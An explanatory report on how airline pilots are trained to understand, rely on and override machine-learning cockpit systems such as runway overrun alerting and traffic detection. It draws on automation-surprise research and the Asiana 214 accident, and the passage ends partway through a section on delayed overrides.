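# Recurrent training for pilots on cockpit AI: functions, limitations and appropriate use

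## Cockpit AI and how airline pilots are trained

Cockpit AI means systems that pilots use in flight or in flight preparation and whose outputs come wholly or partly from machine learning. An output is anything the system gives the pilot, such as a detection of another aircraft, an alert, a value, a recommended airport, or an action like steering. Airline pilots already work with a great deal of automation, including autopilots, flight management computers and collision warnings, but programmers wrote nearly all of its rules. Systems that learn their behaviour from data are only now reaching airliners. Pilots who use them need to know what they do, where they stop being reliable, and when to override them by rejecting a recommendation or by stopping or reversing an action. Much of that knowledge has to come from recurrent training, the training and checking that a qualified pilot must repeat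 at fixed intervals.

Very few airline pilots have yet flown with cockpit AI, so most of what researchers know about how pilots use and misuse automated help comes from decades of studies of conventional automation. How well those findings apply to cockpit AI depends on how machine learning differs from those earlier systems.

### How a learned system differs from a programmed one

Runway overrun alerting, which warns pilots that a landing aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway, shows the difference well because engineers can build it either way. The Brazilian manufacturer Embraer calls its version the Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System (ROAAS). According to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026), its algorithms use the aircraft's speed, mass, flap setting and braking capability, along with the state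 of the runway, to recalculate throughout the final approach whether the available distance is still enough. If it is not, the system alerts the crew, who can then break off the landing or, once on the ground, change how they brake.

In a rule-based version, an engineer writes that calculation as a formula or a set of tables, adds a margin, and programs an alert to appear whenever the distance needed exceeds the distance left. Anyone who can read the code can trace an alert to the line that produced it. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes ordinary programming similarly: given stable inputs, the machine does exactly what its programmers specified, and at least a software analyst can explain why.

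In a learned version, engineers choose a mathematical form with many adjustable numbers and fit those numbers to examples. One of the simplest forms is the multi-layer perceptron, a neural network made of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ by weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, adds a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a fixed curve $\varphi$:

$$h = \varphi(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

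The results from one layer become the inputs of the next. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers on the example cases come close to the known right answers. The network's handling of wet runways is spread across its weights rather than written by a person as a rule, and reading the weights one by one explains very little.

This does not mean that the system keeps learning in service. Brazil's civil aviation authority, ANAC, announced in December 2025 that Embraer had used multi-layer perceptrons in a ROAAS in "frozen" versions, whose weights no longer change. (ANAC said the networks were used because they calculate quickly with little memory, which suggests that they replace a larger computation.) A frozen network always produces the same output for the same input, but its output for untested inputs is uncertain. A later software update can also change the weights, and the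 system may then behave somewhat differently.

Many outputs of machine-learning systems are uncertain. A network that looks for other aircraft in a camera image computes a score, which counts as a detection if it is above a threshold that the designers choose. The designers may also show the pilot a confidence indication, a display of the system's estimate of how likely an output is to be correct. If the scores are accurate, about nine in ten detections scored at 0.9 will be real. But a network can give a high score to something quite unlike its training examples, so the confidence indication can be wrong too.

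Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes an error from the early research of Daedalean, which develops camera-based systems for aircraft. An aircraft-detection network labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images had shown the Robinson R66, a helicopter whose rotor pylon is roughly triangular, like a cone. No component had failed, and the false detection would probably have looked the same to a pilot as a true one.

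Designers deal with this partly by limiting the system to its operational design domain, the set of conditions under which they designed and tested it. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) shows how specific these conditions can be, using the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from optical sensor data, and a conventional controller uses the estimate to hold the runway centreline. The operating context is taxiing at about 25 knots in low visibility, on a wet runway, at dusk, with no crosswind. The hazard is that the aircraft strays further from the centreline than allowed, for example because the markings are obscured.

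If standing water hides the markings, the camera still works, and a network of this kind will generally still return a position from the image, but a less accurate one. Designers can add a monitor that warns when conditions fall outside the design domain, but it covers only the conditions they thought to measure. Performance can therefore degrade outside the domain without a fault message.

Conventional automation can also mislead pilots without warning, for instance when a sensor feeds it a plausible but false value, so the difference is one of degree. But engineers can usually work out in advance which inputs would make a programmed system produce a wrong output. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warned that the behaviour of data-driven systems may be hard to specify fully through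 requirements and may be sensitive to changes in operating context or data quality. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which sets out guidance for companies seeking approval, also lists limits to human comprehension among the main challenges.

Training pilots to use a learned system is difficult because a manual cannot list every way the system will go wrong, and explaining the network's mathematics would not help much. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* argues that no amount of theoretical training will let pilots follow the reasoning of an advanced AI assistant unless its designers add a layer of explanation. Pilots can, however, learn the system's design domain, the information it uses, and the signs that a flight is drifting outside the tested conditions.

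### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI systems by how the work divides between the system and the person using it. The scale runs from 0 to 3.

| Level | EASA's description, in short | Cockpit example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions | Software that sorts engine data during flight and shows the crew nothing |
| 1 | Assists a person in gathering information, analysing it or deciding | An alert that the aircraft may overrun the runway |
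| 2 | Takes automatic decisions or actions under human oversight | Automatic taxiing that the crew monitor and can disconnect |
| 3 | Operates with limited or no real-time human intervention | A system that lands the aircraft alone after the pilots have become incapacitated |

The examples for Levels 0 and 3 are hypothetical, but ANAC placed Embraer's neural-network ROAAS at Level 1. EASA's concept paper includes a case study with Boeing on automatic taxiing. Inside Unmanned Systems' account of the paper describes what appears to be the same system, in which a laser scanner detects obstacles and the flight crew monitor the operation and can override or disconnect it at any time. That fits EASA's wording for Level 2.

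A pilot cannot tell from the level whether a system is learned or programmed. An ordinary autopilot flies the aircraft for hours without any machine learning, while a ROAAS built on neural networks can only issue warnings.

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes two halves of each of the upper three levels. Level 1A is machine-learning support, and 1B is a "cognitive assistant". At 2A the system completes tasks the pilot requests, whereas at 2B it can take the initiative and negotiate with the pilot. A human can still step in at 3A but not at 3B. The paper puts the important threshold between 2A and 2B. One can reasonably argue that AI below this threshold is just more automation, whereas pilots above it would be working with something that today's cockpits do not contain. If that is right, findings from conventional automation should carry over fairly well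 to Level 1 and 2A systems and less safely to higher levels.

Pilot training mostly concerns Levels 1 and 2. A Level 0 system gives the crew nothing to misread. Guidance for Level 3, which includes operations where the human is somewhere else or not present at all, is still in draft. EASA (2026) opened it for comment in June in a proposed third issue of its concept paper.

### What had reached the cockpit by late 2026

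Overrun alerting is the furthest along. ANAC's December 2025 announcement came with a special condition, a set of extra requirements that an authority writes when a new technology does not fit its existing certification rules. In July 2026, EASA approved a ROAAS for the E-Jet E2, Embraer's family of regional airliners, after ANAC certified it (Donald, 2026, *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA*).

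Taken together, these two events may well mean that European airlines now have an approved neural network in the cockpit, but the public record does not settle it. ANAC did not name the aircraft type. Donald and Le Journal de l'Aviation mention only algorithms, not neural networks, in reporting the E2 approval. Embraer also fits a ROAAS to a business jet, the Praetor 600E, according to Aviation Business Journal's *Embraer’s Next‑Generation Praetor 600E Earns Triple Certification From ANAC, FAA, and EASA*. An E2 pilot could not tell from the trade press whether the alert comes from a formula or a neural network, and would have to find out from the manufacturer or the airline.

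Traffic detection systems search camera images for other aircraft, including ones that do not broadcast their position. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected that the first AI applications might be overrun alerting and then traffic detection, within twelve months. No certification of a machine-learning traffic detector had been found by early December 2026, so its status is unconfirmed. Work on the technology goes back several years. AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* describes the second of two joint research projects with EASA, which used Daedalean's detector as its test case.

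The first of those projects dealt with visual landing guidance, in which a network finds the runway in a camera image and the system computes guidance from it. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its own report on the idea in 2022, with the same company as partner. That report concerned general aviation, meaning mostly private and light aircraft. Daedalean has tested its guidance on a tablet in the cockpit of a small Eclipse jet. There is no sign yet of an approved version for airliners.

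Diversion assistants are prototypes. One, built by the European research project HAIKU, helps a crew choose a new destination when the weather deteriorates or an airport closes. It compares runway length with aircraft category and fuel with distance, and considers other factors such as passengers' onward connections. The crew can discuss the options with it before deciding. Another HAIKU prototype helps a pilot flying alone who has been startled by a sudden event, which disrupts thinking for around 20 seconds. It directs the pilot to the instruments that matter. Licensed pilots have taken part in simulations with the project's prototypes, but *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* says the designs are at a relatively early stage.

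Cockpit assistants were demonstrated in autumn 2026, but no approvals were reported. FOR-DEC AI, made by Kairós Aeroespacial, was one of ten finalists chosen from 50 entries in a contest at EASA's AI conference in Cologne in September. Being a finalist does not show that the software is safe or useful in service. Its name echoes a decision routine that many European crews learn (facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check). It helps a crew organise information, compare options and identify what is uncertain. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, quotes the company as saying that "the pilot remains the decision-maker".

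Language models are also moving closer to the cockpit. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* predicted that cockpit assistants would not use them for now, citing its interpretation of the EU's AI Act and the models' tendency to make things up. But in May 2026 Airbus signed an agreement with Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, and Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026) lists pilot assistance among the first intended uses. Such plans can take many years to result in certified equipment, and may never do so.

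Authorities are approving these systems one at a time. In Europe, EASA applies its concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions, while general rules on AI, including training requirements, are still in preparation.

### A pilot's training life

*Pilot training review* (Fletcher, 2017), a literature review for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, describes the usual route to becoming an airline pilot in Britain. Trainees get a private pilot's licence, then build up flying hours, study theory, and go on to advanced training in aircraft and simulators. A full-time integrated course takes 16 to 20 months, while a modular course lets them earn the same qualifications at their own pace. They finish with a "frozen" airline transport pilot licence, which lets them work as a first officer, the junior of the two pilots, and becomes a full licence once they have flown enough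 hours. (In the United States, airline first officers need the full airline certificate, which normally takes 1,500 flight hours.) Since 2006, trainees have also been able to train for a multi-crew pilot licence, which prepares them from the start for a particular airline and aircraft type.

The next stage is the type rating, the qualification to fly one type of aircraft. Pilots learn that type's automation and how to manage its systems through a technical ground course, simulator sessions and practice landings in the real aircraft. A pilot who later moves to another type takes a shortened version. A pilot who stays on the type but has to fly a variant or use different equipment takes differences training, which covers only what is new. Pilots already flying for an airline will mostly be introduced to cockpit AI through differences training, for example when the airline fits a new alerting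 system to some of its aircraft.

After that, recurrent training goes on for the rest of the career. Fletcher lists its purposes as refreshing knowledge and skills (emergencies above all), introducing new equipment and procedures, and making sure that pilots are still proficient. It includes:

- ground school, in a classroom or on a computer, on systems, procedures and rule changes;
- simulator sessions, some of them line-oriented, meaning that a crew fly a realistic trip from start to finish and deal with whatever goes wrong;
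- proficiency checks, in which an examiner grades the pilot's handling of set manoeuvres and failures, usually in a simulator;
- line checks, in which a check pilot watches the crew on a normal flight.

The usual intervals differ between Europe and the United States. The European intervals below come from the EU's rules on air operations and aircrew licensing, and the American ones come from Part 121 of the federal aviation regulations, which governs scheduled airlines.

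| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Ground and simulator training | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |
| Proficiency check | Operator's check every 6 months; check to renew the type rating every 12 months, often combined with an operator's check | Captains: a check every 12 months, and every 6 months either a check or simulator training. First officers: a check or a line-oriented session every 24 months, and every 12 months either a check or simulator training |
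| Line check | Every 12 months | Every 12 months, for captains |

In Europe, training in crew resource management, which covers communication, workload and teamwork, runs on a longer cycle that includes all the main topics within three years. Instead of the standard scheme, many US airlines follow an Advanced Qualification Program, in which the FAA approves a curriculum, normally with a 24-month cycle, based on the airline's own analysis of its pilots' tasks. European airlines can get approval to replace the operator's six-monthly checks with evidence-based training.

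Competency-based training grades pilots on defined, observable behaviours, such as how they monitor the flight path or share out work, instead of counting hours or completed tasks. Evidence-based training is a form of competency-based recurrent training whose scenarios come from accident, incident and flight data. Fletcher found that airlines increasingly use competency-based methods because pilots cannot rehearse every situation that might arise in a modern cockpit. This reasoning applies even more strongly to learned systems, whose failures are harder to list beforehand.

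The same review covered research on conventional aircraft up to 2015. Less encouragingly, Fletcher found many studies that documented a problem with pilots' performance, for example in monitoring or in awareness of the automation, and recommended training for it without describing how to design or deliver that training. There were also few evaluations of whether courses worked.

### How pilots rely on a system

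In research on automation, a mental model is a pilot's working idea of what a system does, what information it uses, and when it fails. A useful mental model of an overrun alert might be that the system compares the distance the aircraft needs with the distance available, and that it relies on a value for the runway's condition. A pilot with this model can see that if the runway is more slippery than that value implies, the absence of an alert proves little. This doesn't require knowing what a perceptron is. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that the system measures the water on the runway ahead, so a pilot who thinks it does has a worse model, and may not discover the mistake when landing on dry runways.

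Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own checking. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a crew may continue to a flooded runway without reconsidering the stopping distance because no overrun alert sounds. It also leads to commission errors, in which people act on a wrong output, such as when a crew accept the airport a diversion assistant recommends although the weather report in front of them shows a crosswind above the aircraft's limit.

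Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how dependable the system is in the current situation. A pilot might rightly rely on a traffic detector on a clear afternoon but discount it when flying towards a low sun, if low sun is outside the detector's design domain. EASA names both over-trust and under-trust as risks of AI in aviation. Under-trust can develop after several false alerts, making a crew slow to believe a true one.

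The pilot's response should also depend on the consequences of a mistake. A needless go-around (breaking off the landing and flying another approach) takes a few minutes and some fuel, but ignoring an overrun alert could lead to the loss of the aircraft. A crew can therefore be right to act on an alert they half doubt. A recommended diversion usually leaves more time to decide, so the same doubt is a good reason to check first.

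## How gaps in knowledge lead pilots to misread a system

A pilot with an incomplete understanding of a system can misread it even when it is working correctly. One Boeing 737-300 crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did so without changing the cruise altitude stored in the flight management system (FMS), the computer that holds the planned route and can fly it through the autopilot and autothrottle. When the aircraft reached the displayed start of descent, it stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots while the crew tried to work out why. After the crew started the descent themselves, the FMS took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path.

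*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) includes, among many similar accounts, one of a crew who took a point on their display to mean that the aircraft would descend there. Nothing had failed, but the aircraft would descend at that point only if the stored cruise altitude was right.

These misreadings tend to develop in steps. Training leaves out a condition or explains it badly, and pilots fill the gap with something they already know, often from flying by hand. They then expect the wrong behaviour from the system and interpret an output, or its absence, to fit that expectation. The evidence for these steps comes from airline pilots using conventional automation. Nobody has yet published comparable studies of airline pilots who use cockpit AI in service.

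### What training leaves out

Sometimes pilots are not told about a function at all, as when Boeing's manuals for the 737 MAX did not mention a flight-control function that could push the nose down. More often the information is available, but not in a form that helps pilots understand how the system works.

*Training Managed Descent Modes* describes what researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found about one automation mode when they went through an airline's Airbus A320 training materials line by line. A mode is a setting that determines what the automation controls and which targets it follows. In the managed descent mode, the computer works out a path down from cruise altitude that lets the aircraft keep to its planned speeds with the engines at idle. Together, the handbooks and courses covered the mode fairly completely, but any single document left out much of it. The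 computer-based course was the worst. It opened with an approach to Cairo of a kind that this airline's domestic pilots would almost never fly, and on the next slide the aircraft had already passed the point where it should have started descending, before the course had explained how the mode normally works.

In an interview, one pilot described being too high in this mode and raising the target speed to get down sooner. The engines spooled up but the aircraft descended no faster, and the pilot wondered, "why is it doing that?" In many situations a pilot speeds up by lowering the nose, which also steepens the descent, and this pilot seems to have expected the automation to do the same. But this mode uses the nose to hold the path, so extra speed has to come from the engines.

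Hutchins and Holder, who ran the project, reported in 2001 that pilots explain the automation to themselves with a few simple models, such as this one, that their training never covered. The models are aerodynamically sound and often give the right answer. They fail where the automation divides the work differently from a human pilot.

Airlines have long relied on pilots to learn the rest in service. Learmount, reporting for FlightGlobal on an FAA human factors team's review, wrote that most pilots said they learned automation mainly on the job and needed about a year to become competent. The San Diego project followed 15 pilots who were moving to the A320 from older types. Hutchins (2007), in *Measuring Change in Pilots' Conceptual Understandings of Autoflight*, found that they mastered the modes in which the pilot dials in a target before those in which the computer supplies it. After 18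 months, their understanding of the complex computer-managed modes was still changing.

That result is tentative because Hutchins measured understanding indirectly, from how often pilots used certain terms in interviews and which terms they used together. Hutchins's slides on the study also show that only seven of the 15 pilots gave the last interview. But there are good reasons to expect pilots to learn these systems poorly from service flying. Mumaw (2000) listed several in a Boeing presentation, *What's it doing now?*: the displays give too little feedback about the system's state, no instructor is there to explain, and a complex system can seem inconsistent to someone who doesn't know its structure. Mumaw also thought that courses for pilots new to these cockpits taught "how" but not "why" or "when".

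### What pilots did not know

Sarter and Woods studied the FMS in three ways and published the results in 1992 and 1994. They began by sending a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 at one airline. Of the 135 who replied, about two thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it still had modes and features they did not understand. The replies may overstate the problem, since pilots with a grievance have more reason to answer, but their descriptions of particular surprises are still informative.

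The largest group of reports concerned vertical navigation, the part of the FMS that manages climbs and descents. Twenty-five pilots could not picture the path the FMS had calculated, and another 28 reports described the automation changing mode without a command. For example, if a pilot asks for too steep a climb, the system may drop the requested rate to protect the airspeed. The second-largest group, 54 reports, concerned data entry. The airline used three slightly different versions of the FMS software, and one version could reject an entry that worked in another.

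Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews during 15 simulator sessions of their conversion course. Trouble with basic tasks, such as typing data in the right format, mostly disappeared after the early sessions. Questions about how the parts of the system affected each other remained at the end. The course had given pilots recipes that stopped working when the situation differed from the one they had been taught.

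The third study tested this directly in a simulator. Twenty pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with tasks and questions that Sarter and Woods had designed to expose particular gaps in knowledge. Fourteen of the pilots averaged about 1,000 hours in such cockpits, and the other six were just finishing the conversion course. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any one routine task, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern, but more than 14 fell short on each of seven other tasks.

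The most striking example was an abandoned take-off. On this aircraft, the autothrottle moves the thrust levers to take-off power and releases them only at 64 knots. A pilot who abandons the take-off at 40 knots must therefore disconnect the autothrottle, or it may push the levers forward again. When asked what they would do at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 pilots described pulling back the levers, applying reverse thrust and braking, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. One of the four who did mention it thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what it prevented.

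Some pilots knew how the autothrottle behaved during take-off but did not use that knowledge. Psychologists call knowledge inert when a person can state it but does not apply it in a situation that calls for it. A pilot can therefore pass a written test and still make the mistake in the aircraft.

Many participants also did not know they had these gaps. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Sarter and Woods attributed this to pilots relying on a few familiar modes, so that they seldom meet situations in which they would discover what they have misunderstood. If that is right, asking pilots what they need to be taught will miss some of the worst gaps.

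This small study covered a single aircraft type and used deliberately difficult events, so its failure rates are weak evidence of how often such errors happen on ordinary flights. The pilots also flew without a normal second crew member to catch mistakes. Two of the pilots who left out the disconnection argued that they could have held the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not expect the levers to move would do so in time. Their doubt seems reasonable, but they did not test it.

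A later and larger study found similar gaps. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which properly working automation had done something unexpected, and 178 of the questionnaires were usable. The table gives the share of pilots whose explanations were all acceptable.

| What the aircraft did | What explains it | Pilots with acceptable explanations |
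|---|---|---|
| Flew through the runway's radio centreline after a sharp turn | It was turning too late and too gently, as a human pilot might | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot set a lower altitude | It had already begun to capture the altitude set before and ignored new inputs | 49% |
| Did not turn after take-off when the pilot selected a heading | It holds the take-off track up to a certain height | 48% |
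| Did not join the approach to a new runway | The change had left a break in the stored route | 29% |
| Missed altitude restrictions in a programmed descent | The result depends on calculations hidden from the crew | 21% |

The order in this table supports what Hutchins and Holder had found. Pilots did best where the automation faced the same problem as someone flying by hand, worse where it followed a rule with no equivalent in manual flight, and worst where the explanation lay in stored data and hidden calculations. A neural network belongs at the bottom of the table or below it, because its errors have no counterpart in hand flying and even people who can inspect its calculations can't understand them.

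Captains in the sample averaged about 10,900 flying hours and first officers about 2,400, but neither flying hours nor experience with automation predicted who gave good explanations. Some wrong answers may reflect unfamiliar equipment, as the questionnaire told pilots to answer whether or not the event could happen on their current type. In the Sarter and Woods experiment, however, experienced pilots did clearly better than new ones on three tasks and were much less likely to forget to engage a mode. Experience seems to help pilots with situations that come up often.

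The problem persisted despite newer aircraft and courses. The FAA's joint government-industry working group on flight deck automation examined accidents, incident reports and observations of normal flights. Its 2013 report found that pilots still commonly had trouble selecting, tracking and understanding autoflight modes. It also found that pilots frequently deal with risks before they cause harm, and that the aviation system depends on this. Accident records include few of these successes, so they make pilots' understanding look worse than it is in daily use.

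### Looking at an output without understanding it

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) used eye tracking to check whether pilots miss things on a display because they aren't looking. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines flew a simulated one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles, and the researchers then tested the pilots' knowledge of the modes.

*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, gives the results of an experiment with 20 pilots. During the cruise, the experimenters arranged for the aircraft to be in a vertical navigation mode called VNAV ALT, in which it will not begin its descent at the planned point. The displays correctly showed the name of the mode. Four pilots made sure they had the right mode before the descent was due. Of the other 16, nine looked straight at the letters "VNAV ALT" and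 did nothing. Many of those whose aircraft then failed to descend said they were surprised and did not know why it had happened.

There were at least two different problems. Seven of the 16 pilots never looked at the mode display, which fits the study's wider finding that pilots watched basic values such as speed and altitude far more than the indications of what the automation was doing. Telling these seven to look more often might help, but it would not have helped the nine who did look. Some of the nine may have noticed only "VNAV" and missed the second half of the label, while others may have read the whole label without knowing what it implied. Mumaw and Billman point out that eye-tracking alone cannot distinguish between these possibilities, so they recommend also testing pilots' knowledge and recording their actions.

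A pilot who doesn't know that a mode can block the descent has little reason to check the mode before descending. An A320 pilot quoted in UC San Diego's *A Second Interview Excerpt* would command a climb by pushing a knob, forgetting that this works only when the computer is also steering, and "thirty seconds later" wonder why the aircraft was still level. Looking at the mode display then cleared up the confusion. A delay of half a minute matters little in cruise, but close to the ground it can be most of the time available.

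### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 operated by Asiana Airlines hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces a gap in knowledge from training to the crash.

The crew were flying a visual approach in good weather, but five nautical miles from the runway they were well above the correct path. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew have set. They had set 3,000 feet in case they had to break off the landing. The aircraft was below that altitude, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

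With the autopilot in that mode, moving the levers to idle switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control airspeed. The display showed the change, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed it.

The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle would add power if the aircraft became too slow. The 777 has a function that can activate an inactive autothrottle when speed drops too far, but it does not work in HOLD mode. A pilot who has heard of the function could easily mistake it for a general safeguard.

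The crew had one more chance to fix the problem, even without knowing it existed. Asiana's procedure for a visual approach was to switch off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, at the same time. The crew did not do this, though according to AIN's *Asiana 214* it would have reset the autothrottle and let it control speed again.

At 500 feet, the engines were still at idle and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700, so the speed was going to keep falling. Asiana's rules required a go-around at that point. A quick glance could have missed the problem, because the speed had just fallen to the correct 137 knots and the aircraft was only slightly high. At about 200 feet, the crew realised that they were low and slow. They began a go-around below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

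The NTSB concluded that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not adequately explained the autothrottle and its links to the autopilot, which made this kind of error more likely. Autothrottles of this kind had been on the 777 for 18 years, but Robert Sumwalt, a board member and former airline pilot, noted that some other pilots had been confused by the system too (Los Angeles Times, *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says*, 2014). NTSB (2014) recommended that the FAA require better 777 training on autothrottle modes and the logic of the wake-up function, including better training for instructors.

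A faulty mental model explains only part of the accident. The airspeed was displayed throughout, and any of the three pilots could have acted on it without knowing what HOLD meant. The NTSB also blamed fatigue, poor communication, weak supervision by the instructor and too little training in visual approaches. The knowledge gap most likely contributed by making the pilots feel less need to watch the airspeed. People check a value less carefully when they believe a machine is keeping it within limits, and the NTSB named reliance on automation as one reason for the poor monitoring.

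### What machine learning adds

In all these cases the automation followed rules its programmers had written, and in the worst of them the display showed a correct cue. A pilot who understood the automation better could have read "HOLD" or "VNAV ALT" and known what to expect. A learned system can give a wrong output without any such cue, so a pilot may have to judge the output from information the system does not show. The four misreadings below are inferences from how these systems work and from the research above. No study has yet measured how often airline pilots make them.

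A pilot can mistake a confidence indication for a probability of safety. Suppose a visual landing system shows 97% confidence that it has found the runway. Even if that figure is accurate, it doesn't cover whether another aircraft is on the runway or whether the surface is slippery. The figure is also an average over many situations. Suppose a system makes 1,000 detections of other aircraft, each with 90% confidence, and 900 are real. The figure is accurate overall, but 950 of the detections might have been made in ordinary light, with 880 of them real, and 50 towards a low sun, with only 20 real. The pilot flying into the sun would see "90%" when the true figure for that situation is 40%.

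Silence is easy to take for an all-clear. How much a quiet traffic display should reassure a crew depends on how likely it was that another aircraft was there to begin with ($p$), how often the system detects one that is there ($d$), and how often it reports one that is not ($f$). By Bayes' rule, which gives the chance of something in the light of new evidence:

$$P(\text{aircraft} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

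Take invented but plausible numbers: a chance of an unseen aircraft of $p = 2\%$, a detection rate of $d = 95\%$ and a false alarm rate of $f = 1\%$. If the detector stays silent, the chance of an unseen aircraft falls from 2% to about 0.1%. If glare cuts the detection rate to 40%, the chance after silence is about 1.2%, roughly twelve times as high, but the display looks the same. Conventional systems can mislead pilots in this way too. Some of the pilots tested by Sarter and Woods took several minutes to notice that their descent path guidance had disappeared from a display they were looking at. In that case the display did change, whereas a traffic detector that misses an aircraft shows the same thing as when no aircraft is there.

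Pilots can mistake an AI assistant's fluency for knowledge. A clear, detailed answer from a person is decent evidence that they have looked into the matter, but a language model can produce one whether or not it has the facts. If a crew asks an assistant about the approach lights at a diversion airport, it may describe them in full from an outdated document, or make them up, in the same confident style as a correct answer. A pilot who doesn't know what a cryptic label such as "VNAV ALT" means has some chance of noticing the gap, but a well-written sentence gives no obvious sign that anything needs looking up.

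Finally, a pilot can mistake an input outside the system's design domain for a normal one. For instance, the taxiing network described earlier may keep giving a position when standing water hides the runway markings. A pilot would often notice at once that the scene was odd, but that helps only if the pilot knows that water affects the system. A pilot who thinks the system steers by satellite position alone has no reason to connect the puddles with the number on the display.

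Pilots would also find these errors harder to unlearn on the line. The 737 crew whose aircraft failed to descend found out within minutes that they had misunderstood the system. A crew who trust a quiet traffic display in glare will nearly always meet no other aircraft, or pass one without seeing it, and finish the flight more confident than before. If pilots still had gaps in their knowledge after years with systems that visibly surprised them, it seems optimistic to expect them to discover the limits of a machine-learned system by using it.

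### Does a better explanation help?

Research on conventional automation mostly supports closing these gaps by telling pilots more about how a system works. Mauro and colleagues argue that pilots don't need engineering detail, but should know what each mode controls, what data it uses, what its targets are, and what it does when it reaches or misses them. However, an experiment outside aviation suggests that some kinds of explanation can backfire with AI.

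In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a job application letter under time pressure with an AI assistant that suggested the next sentence. All had little prior understanding of such tools. Before writing, some watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the rest watched one that also explained how it works. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some suggestions, at a fixed rate, to see who would catch them.

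Rismani and colleagues expected participants who received the fuller explanation to catch more of the flawed suggestions. These participants did understand the system better and found it easier to use, but they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions, and their letters contained more grammatical errors. The researchers think that understanding the system may have led participants to trust it too much.

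Another explanation, which the experiment does not rule out, is that the video taught them about the wrong thing. The researchers had inserted the spelling mistakes themselves, and language models rarely misspell words. Someone who had learned how these models produce text might reasonably have looked for other faults and missed the misspellings. If so, the problem is explaining how a system works without explaining how it fails in the task at hand.

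The result should carry limited weight for pilots. The participants were beginners who had seen a short video, and a grammatical mistake in a letter poses no danger. Airline pilots train for weeks, work in pairs with set cross-checks, and are graded on monitoring by examiners. The effect may also not be robust. In a preliminary study with eight people, only 11% of the suggestions accepted by the group with the fuller explanation were flawed, compared with 22% for the other group. Rismani and colleagues also cite research in which drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, were better at overriding its unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only the controls.

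The cruise control and writing assistant findings are compatible if the value of an explanation depends on whether it lets people predict errors. People who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control or an autothrottle can predict when it will stop helping. For example, a pilot who understands HOLD knows that the speed is unprotected. But a pilot can't predict that a neural network will perform poorly in low sun just from knowing that it adds up weighted inputs. That knowledge may still make the pilot feel well informed. Pilots can easily overestimate what they know about a system they use every day, as Sarter and Woods's participants did.

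## Why pilots follow wrong recommendations or override them too late

Even a pilot who knows a system's limits can follow a wrong output, or reject it too late for the aircraft to recover. Before an override, even one as simple as pressing a disconnect button, the crew must notice that something doesn't fit, work out what is wrong, decide what to do and agree on it. The Asiana crew lost roughly 100 feet between realising that they were low and slow and beginning their go-around.

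However, training should not simply make pilots more willing to override recommendations. Seventy-one people died in 2002 after a crew went against a correct instruction from their collision-avoidance system.

### What slows each step

Suppose an airliner is flying an approach guided by a camera-based landing system. The system has mistaken a parallel taxiway for the runway, and the autopilot is steering towards it. The crew have also tuned the conventional radio landing aid, which shows the aircraft drifting away from the runway's centreline.

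To notice the mismatch, a pilot has to compare the two indications. Late in an approach, the crew are also configuring the aircraft, running checklists and talking to controllers, and they can easily skip a comparison that has agreed on every previous flight. AeroSafety World (2010) gives a similar example from a survey of pilots at a US airline. Controllers change the runway late, and the pilots reprogram the FMS but don't notice that the descent mode has changed. Training can build a habit of comparing the two indications at a fixed height. It can't reduce the workload much or help pilots see a mismatch that no instrument shows.

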